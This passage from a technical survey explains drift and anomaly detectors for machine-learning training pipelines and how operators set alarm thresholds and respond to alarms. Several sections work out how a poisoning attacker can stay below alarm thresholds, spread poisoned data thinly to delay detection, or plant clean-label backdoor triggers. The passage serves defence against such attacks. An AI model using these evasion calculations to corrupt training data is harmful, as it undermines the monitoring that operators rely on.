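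The operator can also train a classifier to tell old examples from new ones. The operator labels the reference 0 and the batch 1, trains on part of the combined data and tests on the rest. If the two sets are equally large and come from the same distribution, accuracy should be about 50%. With 1,000 test examples, 550 correct answers would be more than three standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance. The classifier can also indicate which features changed. But this method needs raw past examples and uses up some of them in training, which helps explain its poor results on small samples in the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues. A timestamp or a running record number would let the classifier separate any two batches perfectly, so the operator has to remove such columns first.

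If labels are available, a joint test can include them as another column. Pullu and colleagues tried this on five families of artificial streams in which the labelling rule changed but the distribution of inputs didn't. The tests on single inputs missed the change in four families and detected it in the fifth only because of a flaw in the generator. The kernel and random-projection tests detected a change in all five, but the proportions of the labels may also have changed, so these tests may have detected that rather than the new rule.

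### A window that sets its own length

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, spares the operator from guessing how fast the data will change. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it for a stream of single numbers. In practice these usually record whether each of a model's predictions was wrong, so the method needs labels. ADWIN keeps a window W of recent values and splits it at different points into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. In the form that Khan and Sadaoui give, it signals a change when the averages of the two parts satisfy

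|μ₀ − μ₁| > ε, where ε = √( ln(4|W| / δ) / (2m) ).

Here 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, |W| is the length of the window and δ controls the rate of false alarms. The values in the window must lie between 0 and 1. When a split meets the condition, ADWIN drops the oldest values. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

With δ = 0.01, the threshold ε is 0.117 for a window of 2,000 values split in the middle. It falls to 0.040 for a window of 20,000 values, so a long stable period makes the detector more sensitive. Detecting a sudden change still takes time because the newer part of the window is short at first. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 20,000 stable examples, about 830 more must arrive before the difference of 0.1 exceeds ε.

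The long window also helps detect slow change. If the error rate rises by one percentage point every 1,000 examples, ADWIN should cut the window after about 10,700 examples, whereas a short sliding reference might never show a clear difference. But after the cut, the newer data becomes the reference, whether it reflects a real change or poisoning.

ADWIN is still in use. *A Sysmon Incremental Learning System for Ransomware Analysis and Detection* (2025) describes a malware detector that resets its model when ADWIN signals a change. A related method, KSWIN, uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance to compare an older window of errors with a newer one.

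Better accuracy after such a reset is weak evidence that the detector found a real change. On a stream of electricity data, Gower-Winter and colleagues measured 76.3% accuracy for a simple classifier and 82.3% when ADWIN triggered its resets. Always predicting the previous label gave 84.8%. Neighbouring examples in such streams resemble one another, so frequent retraining on recent data can help even if the alarms come at arbitrary times.

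### Daily summaries and GATE at Meta

The monitor that Shankar and colleagues described in 2023 had to handle daily batches of up to several petabytes, so it reads each day's data once, stores a summary, and uses only the stored summaries for later comparisons. They call this approach partition summarisation.

The engineers' earlier rule, which raised an alert when non-missing values fell by 30%, gave so many false alarms for several reasons. Engineers preferred one limit for all features, but the best limit varied greatly between datasets, and they spent months adjusting it. The rule also gave every feature equal weight, however little the model relied on it. Many features were nearly identical, so a single fault could cause a series of alerts. For example, a dataset might record separately whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds. The engineers silenced the alerts and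 eventually abandoned the rule.

The seven-day rule described earlier adapts to each feature by accepting values in a band within z standard deviations of that feature's recent average. Shankar and colleagues chose seven days partly because engineers' duty rotas are weekly. The band allows for weekends by becoming wider. If a statistic is 0 on weekdays and 1 at weekends, the band for z = 3 reaches up to 1.64, so a fault that raises Wednesday's value to 1.5 is not flagged.

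A steady trend also passes the check. If a statistic rises by the same amount c every day, today's value is 4c above the average of the previous seven days, and the standard deviation of those seven values is 2c. Today's value is therefore two standard deviations above the average, however steep the trend, and never reaches a limit of three standard deviations.

Bands on single features still gave too many false alarms when engineers set them to catch most failures. Shankar and colleagues therefore built GATE, which looks for unusual behaviour in groups of related features.

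1. Group the features. From about a month of summaries, GATE calculates how strongly the features' statistics vary together. It then uses spectral clustering, a method for dividing a network into closely connected parts, to assign each feature to one group. The number of groups is the number of independent directions needed to explain 95% of the variation.
2. Score the day. For every feature, GATE takes the share of non-missing values, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share of the most common value, and the Wasserstein distance from the previous day. It expresses each as a number of standard deviations from its seven-day average, ignores the sign, and averages the results within each group. With v groups, a day becomes a row of 6v numbers.
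3. Compare the day with earlier days. GATE measures the distance from the new row to each earlier row that engineers have not marked as a failure, and averages the smallest of these distances. It raises an alarm if the average is unusually large compared with past averages.
4. Find the cause. If an engineer wants an explanation, GATE lists the most abnormal groups and the most abnormal features in them.

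The last step helped in one case where a model with more than 10,000 features had performed badly for several days. Most of the features had at least one abnormal statistic, so a list of them was useless. Many of the feature names in the most abnormal group referred to audio, which pointed to an audio bug.

Averaging within groups reduces false alarms, but it can also hide an isolated fault. The absolute value of an ordinary score averages about 0.8. If one feature in a group of 100 breaks and scores 15, the group average rises only to about 0.94. GATE also starts from the same seven-day scores as the band, so a steady trend produces much the same row every day.

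Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram models that predict whether a user will click on recommended media. Each dataset covered about a month in the summer of 2022 and had at least 20,000 features. A day counted as a failure if the model's loss rose too far above its weekly average, if its probabilities became badly calibrated, or if users clicked much less than usual. They repeated the test with three levels of severity. The main measure was precision at 90% recall, which is the share of alarms that are real when the threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the failures.

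GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier nearest-neighbour method on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second, for a reported overall average of 2.1. On the first dataset, GATE was also about twice as precise as the simpler methods at the two milder levels of severity, but the Wasserstein test matched it at the most severe level. Computing a score took about five seconds, or 50 seconds with the grouping step.

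In the second dataset, 44% to 59% of days were failures, so an alarm every day would have had that same precision, which left little room for improvement. The first dataset had failures on 17% to 33% of days, or only about five days at the most severe level. In a new deployment, GATE's alarms seemed random for the first week because it had too few earlier days for comparison.

### Auto-Validate by-History at Microsoft

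Microsoft's Auto-Validate by-History, which Tu and colleagues presented in August 2023, creates a separate set of checks for each column. Each check sets either a range for one statistic, such as the number of rows, or an upper limit on the distance from the previous batch. A new batch must pass every check.

The program sets a range by calculating a statistic's mean μ and standard deviation σ over past runs, and accepts values from μ − β to μ + β. For any distribution, the chance that an ordinary value falls outside this range is at most (σ/β)². If 90% of a column's values are usually present, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a range of 85% to 95% has a false-alarm rate of at most 4%. This bound is very cautious, so guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% would take a range of 32 standard deviations each way. For averages and shares, the program instead assumes a normal distribution,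 for which 3.3 standard deviations each way are enough to reach the same rate.

The program then chooses among hundreds of possible checks. To test them, it damages a real batch in ten common ways, such as deleting values, changing units or misspelling words, with 60 variants in all. It repeatedly adds the check that catches the most new faults relative to its expected false alarms, until it reaches the operator's limit on false alarms. For instance, if a table has always listed the 50 US states, the program is likely to require 50 distinct values.

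Tu and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 numerical and 1,000 text columns from Microsoft's pipelines, each with 60 consecutive runs. In 60,000 tests, the program was given 30 runs and checked the real next batch, so any alarm counted as false. In another 40,000, they replaced the next batch with data from a similar column, which the program was supposed to reject. It had the best combination of precision and recall among more than 20 methods. Tools from Google and Amazon rarely raised false alarms but missed many of the replacements. The program needed two or three checks for a typical column and took 1.6 seconds to process 100,000 rows. Four weeks of history gave the best results, but one week gave competitive ones. Using only statistics computed from single batches worked almost as well as using the full set of statistics, so an operator doesn't need to keep the raw data.

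These tests provide little evidence about poisoning, because replacing a whole column is a large change and the program had the most trouble detecting random changes to single characters. The program also relies on past runs being clean, and it can't detect a reversed correlation because it checks each column separately.

GATE is designed to predict whether a retrained model will perform worse, so it should ignore harmless faults. Auto-Validate by-History checks for any departure from a column's past behaviour, which suits a table with many uses.

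### Production monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Pullu and colleagues write in October 2026 that tests on single features, including the population stability index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, dominate production monitoring because they require little computation and are easy to report. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) cites two ready-made tools, Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor and Seldon's Alibi Detect, and *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) mentions a third, Great Expectations. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), monitors typically track both the input features and the model's errors, and after an alert someone investigates, repairs the data pipeline or retrains the model.

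Joint tests need more careful preparation. Pullu and colleagues recommend first checking the source table for faults and sampling the reference and the batch in the same way. They also distinguish between a distance that engineers only monitor and one that triggers action. Their second-best method averages Wasserstein distances along random directions. It caught 83% of the batches with large changes but flagged about 10% of the unchanged ones, because nobody had adjusted its threshold to the data.

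## Choosing the alarm threshold

After choosing a statistic and a reference, the operator must decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. A low threshold produces many false alarms, while a high one misses small changes or detects them only after the model has trained on many changed batches.

### False alarms against missed changes

In the running example, a batch holds 1,000 examples and the standard error of its mean is 0.032. With a limit of three standard errors, the monitor accepts any mean within 0.095 of the reference. If the source has not changed, 0.27% of batch means will still fall outside this range by chance. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, equates this rate to an average of one false alarm every 370 observations. Checking one feature daily would therefore produce about one false alarm a year. Checking 10,000 independent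 features daily would produce about 27 a day, so practically every batch would raise an alarm.

To bring the total back to one a year, the operator can allow each feature only one false alarm in 10,000 years. This is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate among the tests. Here it requires a limit of 5.14 standard errors, or 0.16. The correction also works for correlated features, although the limit is then higher than necessary.

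The table shows the average wait for an alarm when the mean of one feature moves by a given amount and stays there.

| Change in the mean | Limit of 3 standard errors | Limit of 5.14 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 days | 10,000 years |
| 0.032 | 44 days | 160 years |
| 0.063 | 6 days | 3 years |
| 0.095 | 2 days | 62 days |
| 0.16 | 1 day | 2 days |

A change exactly as large as the limit raises an alarm on about half of all days, because chance pushes the batch mean above or below the limit equally often.

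The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The advertising model of Ploshkin and colleagues loses only a small part of its advantage for each day without an update, so its operator could occasionally block a good batch without much harm. But at 27 false alarms a day, the model would never update.

These figures assume that batch means follow a normal distribution and that the operator knows their standard error. Meta's seven-day rule estimates the standard error from seven values, and such an estimate is often too small by chance. With z = 3 and normal data, the rule raises a false alarm on about 4% of unchanged days, or once every 25 days instead of every 370. Very strict limits are also hard to check, because observing a false alarm rate of one in 3.65 million days would require 10,000 years of daily data.

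### Repeated tests and the average run length

Scientists often accept a 5% chance of a false positive in a single test. A monitor that tests every batch at this level will eventually raise a false alarm, and a lower fixed rate only delays it. At the 5% level, with independent batches, the chance of at least one false alarm after n batches is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at the 14th batch and 99% at the 90th.

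The average run length is the expected number of batches before an alarm when nothing has changed. For a 5% test on independent batches, it is 1/0.05 = 20 batches. The waits vary widely, so the first false alarm can come much earlier than the average. SigmaXL simulated a detector with an average run length of 370 and found a median of 255. An alarm limit of three standard errors also has an average run length of 370, and it has an 8% chance of a false alarm within the first 30 batches.

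An operator can instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, explain that a detector with a finite average run length cannot meet this limit, because it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. They recommend limiting the probability when the consequences of a false alarm would be unacceptable, and controlling the average run length when an occasional false alarm is tolerable.

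One way to meet the stricter goal is to make each successive test harder to fail. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give the example of a schedule where test number i gets a share of the total false-alarm probability proportional to 1/i². If the total is 5%, the first batch gets 3% and the hundredth gets 0.0003%. In the running example, the limit starts at 2.2 standard errors and reaches 4.7 on the hundredth day. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this wastes information when the tests reuse the same growing sample, because the correction doesn't account for how much the tests overlap.

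Another option is to set the threshold by simulation. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) monitors a language model that chooses among fixed options, and sets every alarm level so that at most 5% of simulated streams without a shift raise a false alarm. How well this limit holds for the real stream depends on how closely the simulated streams resemble it, and the limit covers only streams of the simulated length.

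### Page's cumulative sum

A limit on single batches discards the evidence from every batch that stays below it. Ten consecutive means at 1.5 standard errors would pass a limit of three, although such a run is almost impossible by chance. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, that carries this evidence forward. Let zₜ be the difference between batch t's mean and the reference mean, in standard errors. The sum starts at C₀ = 0 and follows the rule

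Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

with an alarm when Cₜ exceeds h. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* describes the sum as accumulating deviations greater than k standard errors. The subtraction of k keeps chance variation from building up, and the reset to 0 prevents a long quiet period from hiding a later rise. A second sum, with the sign of zₜ reversed, detects falls.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives δ/2 as the best k for detecting a shift of δ standard errors. A common choice is k = 0.5, which suits a shift of one standard error. SigmaXL gives h = 4.77 for an average run length of 370, which is also the average run length for the three-standard-error limit. In the following sequence, the true mean rises by one standard error on day 4.

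| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zₜ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Cₜ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.8 |

The sum raises an alarm on day 10, the seventh day of the shift, although no single batch reached two standard errors. Standard run-length calculations give the following average number of batches before an alarm.

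| Shift in standard errors | Limit of 3 standard errors | CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 35 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than a limit on single batches does, but it is slightly slower for large shifts, so some operators run both. Its advantage on small shifts grows with the number of features. By a standard approximation, limiting false alarms to one a year across 10,000 features raises CUSUM's threshold h to about 14. CUSUM then detects a shift of one standard error in about 28 days, compared with 160 years for the single-batch limit.

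This sensitivity makes an accurate reference essential. A reference mean estimated from only 1,000 examples typically differs from the true mean by about one standard error. CUSUM would accumulate that error like a lasting shift and raise an alarm after about ten clean batches.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, summarise the classical optimality result for CUSUM. In its general form, the method multiplies likelihood ratios:

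Mₜ = (p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)) · max(Mₜ₋₁, 1),

where p₀ and p₁ are the probability densities before and after the change. For normal data whose mean moves by δ standard errors, the logarithm of the ratio is δ(zₜ − δ/2), which is the earlier rule with k = δ/2 apart from the factor δ. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a detector by its average delay for the least favourable time of change and the least favourable data before it. Among all detectors with the same average run length, CUSUM has the smallest such delay. Lorden proved this in the limit of very rare false alarms, and later work made it exact.

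The proof assumes that the operator knows both distributions. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) calls this assumption very strong and notes that the model of the change is usually unknown in practice. In a poisoning attack, the attacker chooses the second distribution.

### Betting that the data has changed

A conformal test martingale needs neither distribution. It tests whether the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent examples from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that works as a series of bets.

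1. Give each new example a score, such as the error of a fixed model on it.
2. Calculate p, the share of all scores so far that are lower, with ties broken at random. If the examples are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier values were.
3. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by 1 + ε(p − 0.5) after each example. With ε = 1, the wealth grows when scores are unusually high; with ε = −1, when they are unusually low.
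4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold c.

Each bet is fair as long as nothing changes, because the multiplier averages 1 over all values of p. Ville's inequality (1939) then implies that the wealth has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a similar bound for a wider family of bets.

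Suppose that after a change every new score exceeds 80% of the earlier ones. With ε = 1, each example multiplies the wealth by 1.3, which takes it from 1 to 100 in 18 examples. Before the change, however, the wealth in a typical stream shrinks by about 4% per example, although the average over all possible streams stays at 1 because a few lucky streams grow very large. After 1,000 unchanged examples, the wealth is typically around 10⁻²⁰, and the same change takes about 190 examples to detect.

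Vovk and colleagues reduce the loss by spreading the wealth over ε = −1, 0 and 1 and moving a little of it between them at every step. They also adapt CUSUM, raising an alarm when the wealth reaches c times its value at some earlier step. The wealth then doesn't have to recover old losses before an alarm, but the method guarantees only that the average run length before a false alarm is at least c.

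They tested these methods on a stream of 1,000 white wines followed by red ones, with models that predicted each wine's quality. With a threshold of 100, the median delay was 55 wines when the score was the signed error of a small neural network, and 720 when it was the absolute error of a support vector model. The median delay was 29 wines for a score that ignored quality and measured only how much a wine's chemistry differed from that of the training examples. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any such score, but it doesn't limit the delay. In some runs the wealth eventually stopped growing because the red wines had joined the earlier examples and no longer looked unusual.

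### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo generalise this approach to other definitions of "unchanged". The operator might only require, for example, that the mean of a bounded quantity stay below some value, while the rest of its distribution varies freely. At each step t, the operator chooses a non-negative multiplier Lₜ whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 while the requirement holds. One of their e-detectors adds a new stake of 1 at every step:

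Mₜ = Lₜ (Mₜ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, and its average run length is at least 1/α. The bets are at best fair, so the expected value of M at the alarm cannot exceed the expected number of stakes, which equals the expected number of steps. Since M must be at least 1/α at an alarm, the expected number of steps must be at least 1/α too.

For example, they tracked the point difference in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They treated an average of −1 or less as the old state and looked for a change to an average above 1. They assumed no particular distribution, only that no difference would exceed 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

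The guarantee on false alarms doesn't require independent or identically distributed data, provided the multipliers are valid for the data. It also holds if an adversary watches the stream and chooses when and how to change it. But the analysis of detection delay typically assumes that the data after the change is independent of the earlier data.

### Faster and more selective detectors

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that when the operator limits the probability of any false alarm, the detection delay of older conformal methods can grow in proportion to the length of the clean period. When the operator instead fixes the average run length γ, the delay can grow with √γ. Their method starts new bets at every step, so some begin just after the change and have no losses to recover. In a simulation where the mean of a normal distribution jumped by 1.2 standard deviations, their method detected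 the changes that came latest in the stream about 350 times faster than the standard method.

For late changes, the delay approaches the best possible value, which is (log T)/D when the change comes after T examples, or (log γ)/D when the average run length is γ. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly an average example distinguishes the new distribution from the old. When the mean of a normal distribution moves by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. With γ = 365,000 examples, or one year of the daily batches in the running example, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 640 examples to detect. A shift of 0.02 takes about 64,000, or more than two months. The theory assumes independent examples and a single abrupt change.

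Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the reference fixed so that changed data cannot enter it. Since a fixed sample only approximates the true distribution, the detector reduces the return on each bet to allow for the possible error. They prove that the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the length of the clean period before the shift, and that no detector with this kind of false-alarm guarantee can avoid such growth. After 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged examples, their detector found shifts two to five times faster than earlier conformal detectors.

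The fee also makes small shifts undetectable. With 1,000 reference examples, the simplest version of the fee has to cover an error of 0.043 in p to have a 95% chance of being large enough. If p averages less than 0.543 after an upward change, betting on the change then loses money however long the change lasts. For a normally distributed feature, this hides shifts smaller than about 0.15 standard deviations. With 100,000 reference examples, the limit falls to about 0.015 standard deviations.

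Some changes should not raise an alarm. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) consider a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the model handles young adults well, it doesn't need retraining when more of them arrive. Their detector, a weighted conformal martingale, gives more weight to earlier examples that resemble the new patients, so it compares young adults mainly with other young adults. A second, unweighted detector monitors only the inputs. If the weighted detector alone raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably moved too far from the earlier data for weighting to compensate.

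The weighted detector limits the chance of a false alarm to 1/c if the relation between inputs and labels stays constant and the weights are correct, but another model has to estimate the weights. Early versions of the paper omitted a necessary condition on how new data may depend on the order of past data. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. They say the correction does not affect their experiments, in which weighting prevented unnecessary alarms but did not speed up the detection of harmful changes. Weighting is risky for a monitor that also has to stop poisoning, because the weights may adapt to an attack that imitates a mild change in the inputs.

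The guarantees can also fail when a learning system monitors its own errors. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts of the next 96 steps in a time series. Forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 true values, so their errors are not exchangeable. In simulations without any change, at most 3 of 60 runs should have raised an alarm. Only 2 or 3 did when each forecast had fresh labels, but 58 or 59 did when the labels overlapped. On real streams, models that were not learning also triggered alarms, so learning alone did not explain the alarms.

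They also found the opposite failure. When a lasting change occurred, the learner adapted within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, while the original, frozen model's errors stayed high. This is another reason to measure every batch with the same saved version of the model.

### Alarms tied to harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm only when the model's performance has fallen by more than the operator is willing to accept. Let R₀ be the model's expected loss on the original data, R₁ its expected loss on the new data, and τ the tolerated increase. The detector tests whether

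R₁ > R₀ + τ.

Neither loss is known exactly, so the detector calculates an upper confidence bound for R₀ and a lower one for R₁. The lower bound must stay valid however often the detector updates it. The detector raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus τ. Suppose the model was wrong on 10% of a clean test set, with an upper bound of 12.5%, and τ is 5 percentage points. The detector then raises an alarm when the lower bound on the new error rate exceeds 17.5%. If the true increase stays within τ, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a level the operator chooses, such as 5%.

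The method places no restriction on how the data changes, but it requires labels and a loss with a known maximum. In one test on distorted handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas tolerated an increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Moving the digits within the image consistently raised an alarm, while blurring them or adding zigzag lines did not, although both distortions were easy to see.

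If the distribution keeps drifting, the method tracks the average loss since monitoring began, which can delay detection. In the example above, if the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 9,000 examples, the overall average passes 17.5% only after another 5,400, and allowing for statistical uncertainty delays the alarm further. Starting a new test at regular intervals avoids this, but then the guarantee covers only the average run length. Prinster and colleagues compared this type of harm-based detector with conformal martingales on three datasets where the relationship between inputs and labels changed. With the probability of any false alarm limited to 1%, the harm-based detector took 475 to 813 examples on average to detect the change, and the conformal martingales took 115 to 192.

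Alarms tied to harm work well for faults and natural shifts, but less well for targeted and backdoor poisoning, which leave the average loss nearly unchanged. The detector also measures the loss of the model already in use, so it does not show what the next model will learn from the new batch.

### Thresholds fitted to past incidents

Engineers often set thresholds by hand. Tu and colleagues reproduce an example for Google's data validation tool that allows no payment type's share to change by more than 0.01. If a type usually accounts for 30% of payments, its share in a batch of 1,000 has a standard error of 0.014, so chance alone would break the rule in about half of such batches. In a batch of a million, the same limit is more than 20 standard errors, so chance would almost never break it.

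Records of past incidents are a more direct guide. An operator who knows which days the model performed badly, as Shankar and colleagues did when they tested GATE, can replay old batches and choose the highest threshold that would have caught most of the bad ones. This method accounts for correlated features and irregular scatter without having to model either. It also counts only the incidents that hurt the model's performance.

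Serious incidents are rare, so the detection rate is hard to estimate. Even if a threshold catches all of the roughly five most severe failures in the first Instagram dataset, its true detection rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. If it caught 20 out of 20, the rate could still be as low as 86%. The operator also has to test the threshold on later incidents, because it will look better than it is on the incidents used to choose it.

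Past faults are a poor guide to deliberate attacks because an attacker who learns the threshold can reduce the change until it no longer triggers the alarm, which a broken sensor cannot do. The records also omit incidents that nobody noticed, so a threshold fitted to those records favours the kinds of change that were already easy to detect.

### What the threshold allows an attacker

Any accepted range lets an attacker alter some data without raising an alarm. Suppose an attacker replaces ordinary examples with ones whose value is 2, and accepts a 2.3% chance per day of raising an alarm. The limit of three standard errors then allows about 16 replacements in each batch of 1,000. The limit of 5.14 standard errors, which the operator adopted only to avoid false alarms from 10,000 features, allows about 50, roughly three times as many in any one feature.

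Detectors that accumulate evidence reduce this allowance, provided their reference does not follow the poisoned data. But slower poisoning still gets more poisoned examples through. Suppose the attacker spreads out the inserted values so that only the mean moves. By Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's formula, a shift half as large takes four times as many examples to detect, so halving the attacker's share of the data doubles the number of poisoned examples that enter before the alarm. If 5% of examples are poisoned and their values average 2, the best possible detector with an average run length of a year needs about 2,600 examples, of which 130 are poisoned. At 2.5%, it needs about 10,200, of which 260 are poisoned.

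A guarantee about false alarms also does not ensure that the detector will find an attack. Shin and colleagues mention that their method can stay valid when an adversary corrupts a fixed fraction of the data. That version treats corruption up to the chosen fraction as normal, so the detector is designed not to react to it.

An operator concerned about poisoning can instead start from the largest shift the model can tolerate. Suppose tests show that this is a shift of 0.05 in a feature's mean, and the operator wants a 95% chance of catching a shift of that size in a single batch. Keeping false alarms to one a year across 10,000 features then requires about 18,400 examples per batch instead of 1,000. If the stream cannot supply that many, the operator has to accept more false alarms, wait for evidence from several batches, or monitor fewer features.

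## What an alarm sets off

When a batch crosses the threshold, the operator has to decide whether the model should learn from it. The right choice depends on what caused the change, which the alarm alone does not show.

### Six responses and their costs

The most cautious response is to hold the batch until someone has reviewed it. This takes staff time, and the model gets older in the meantime. The advertising model described earlier would lose about 0.35 percentage points of its 0.81% gain during a one-week hold.

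Skipping the batch doesn't require a reviewer, but if the change is real, the model stays out of date. The next batch will probably show the same change and raise the alarm again. If the detector compares every batch with a fixed reference, the model could stop learning altogether.

Skipping also can't undo earlier damage. A small shift may take many batches to detect, and by then the model has trained on all of them. The operator can restore a model saved before the shift began, but must know when it began and will lose whatever the model has learned from good data since.

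The operator can also train on the batch but give it less weight. When many contributors supply the data, the operator can also weight each one by its accuracy and its agreement with the shared model, an approach mentioned in *A Novel Pearson Correlation-Based Merging Algorithm for Robust Distributed Machine Learning* (2025). After a real change, however, the contributors who see it first will agree least with the old model, so they lose influence when their data is most useful. Filtering out only the suspicious examples has a similar problem, because after a real change those may be the ones the model most needs.

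Finally, the operator may conclude that the world has changed and make the model adapt faster, for instance by raising the learning rate or discarding old data. If the batch was poisoned, this helps the attacker. Adapting faster can also be a mistake when nobody has tampered with the data. *FedDAA* (2025) criticises earlier methods for treating changes in the inputs or in the label proportions as if the relation between inputs and labels had changed. Those methods then discard old data that would still have been useful.

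The toy model from earlier, which stores one number and moves it a fifth of the way towards each batch's mean, shows the trade-off. Suppose its estimate is 0 and the next five batches all have a mean of 1. The correct estimate is now 1 if the change is real, but still 0 if an attacker caused it.

| Response to the five batches | Estimate afterwards | Error if the change is real | Error if it is poisoning |
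|---|---|---|---|
| Skip them | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Train at half weight, moving a tenth of the way each time | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Train as usual | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adapt faster, moving halfway each time | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The two errors always add up to 1, so changing the response only moves error from one case to the other. If the harm grows with the square of the error and the probability of poisoning is p, the best estimate is 1 − p. An operator who is unsure of the cause should therefore give the batches some weight, but can reduce the error in both cases only by learning more about the cause.

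### Why size does not reveal the cause

The size of a shift sometimes rules out an attacker. If the monitor clips every value of a feature at 3 and an attacker controls 5% of the batch, the attacker can raise the mean by at most about 0.15. A larger rise must have another cause, such as a broken sensor or a real change. But a smaller rise could come from an attacker or from one of these other causes, and the operator rarely knows how much of the batch an attacker controls.

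Most alarms will have innocent causes if attacks are rare. Suppose that out of 1,000 batches, 50 contain a real change, 5 contain poisoning and the rest are unchanged. A detector that flags 90% of the batches with real changes or poisoning, and 1% of the rest, raises about 59 alarms. Only 8% of them are due to poisoning. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in network security, where even very accurate detectors produce too many false alarms because attacks are so rare.

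If attacks and real changes come in the same range of sizes, knowing the size of a shift does not change that 8%. An attacker can arrange this by matching the size of earlier changes that the operator accepted.

The timing of alarms may not help either. *Online AutoML* (2026) examined the alarms of a drift detector that tracks a model's errors, using data from networks of connected devices. When the attack changed labels, the alarms did not clearly coincide with the altered examples. The paper warns against treating drift as proof of poisoning.

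### Evidence that can separate the causes

Useful evidence has to be more likely under one cause than the other. Suppose the unusual records come mainly from new accounts in 80% of poisoned batches and 10% of other flagged batches. Finding this pattern multiplies the odds of poisoning by 8, which raises its probability from 8% to 40%. A second, independent finding of the same strength raises it to 84%.

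Records of where the data came from can also help identify a fault. In the audio bug at Meta, the wrong values came only from people who had installed a new release of the app. Such records are less useful when anyone can contribute data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, consider a malware classifier that trains partly on files from shared platforms. Attackers can upload files to these platforms like any other user, and there are too many files to examine each one closely.

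If contributors are independent, the operator can check whether they agree. Suppose ten hospitals each supply a tenth of a batch, and the batch mean rises from 0 to 0.1. If the mean rose to about 0.1 at every hospital, the change is probably real. If it rose to 1 at one hospital and stayed at 0 at the other nine, that hospital may have a faulty machine, an attacker or a local outbreak. The median of the ten hospital means would still be 0, so using the median would keep the change out of the model, whatever its cause.

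*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes several such rules for systems in which contributors train a shared model without pooling their data. Besides the median, a server can use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, or exclude contributors whose updates look too different. Attackers have responded with updates designed to pass these rules. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) points out that variety among honest contributors also helps attackers. Agreement among contributors also provides no evidence if one attacker controls most of the accounts.

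Checking a random sample of labels by hand can expose mislabelled data. If 5% of the labels in a batch are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. If 0.5% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 600. The check doesn't help against clean-label poisoning, in which every label is correct. Yang, Lie and Papernot simulate an attack of this kind, in which harmless programs are correctly labelled "harmless" but contain a hidden trigger.

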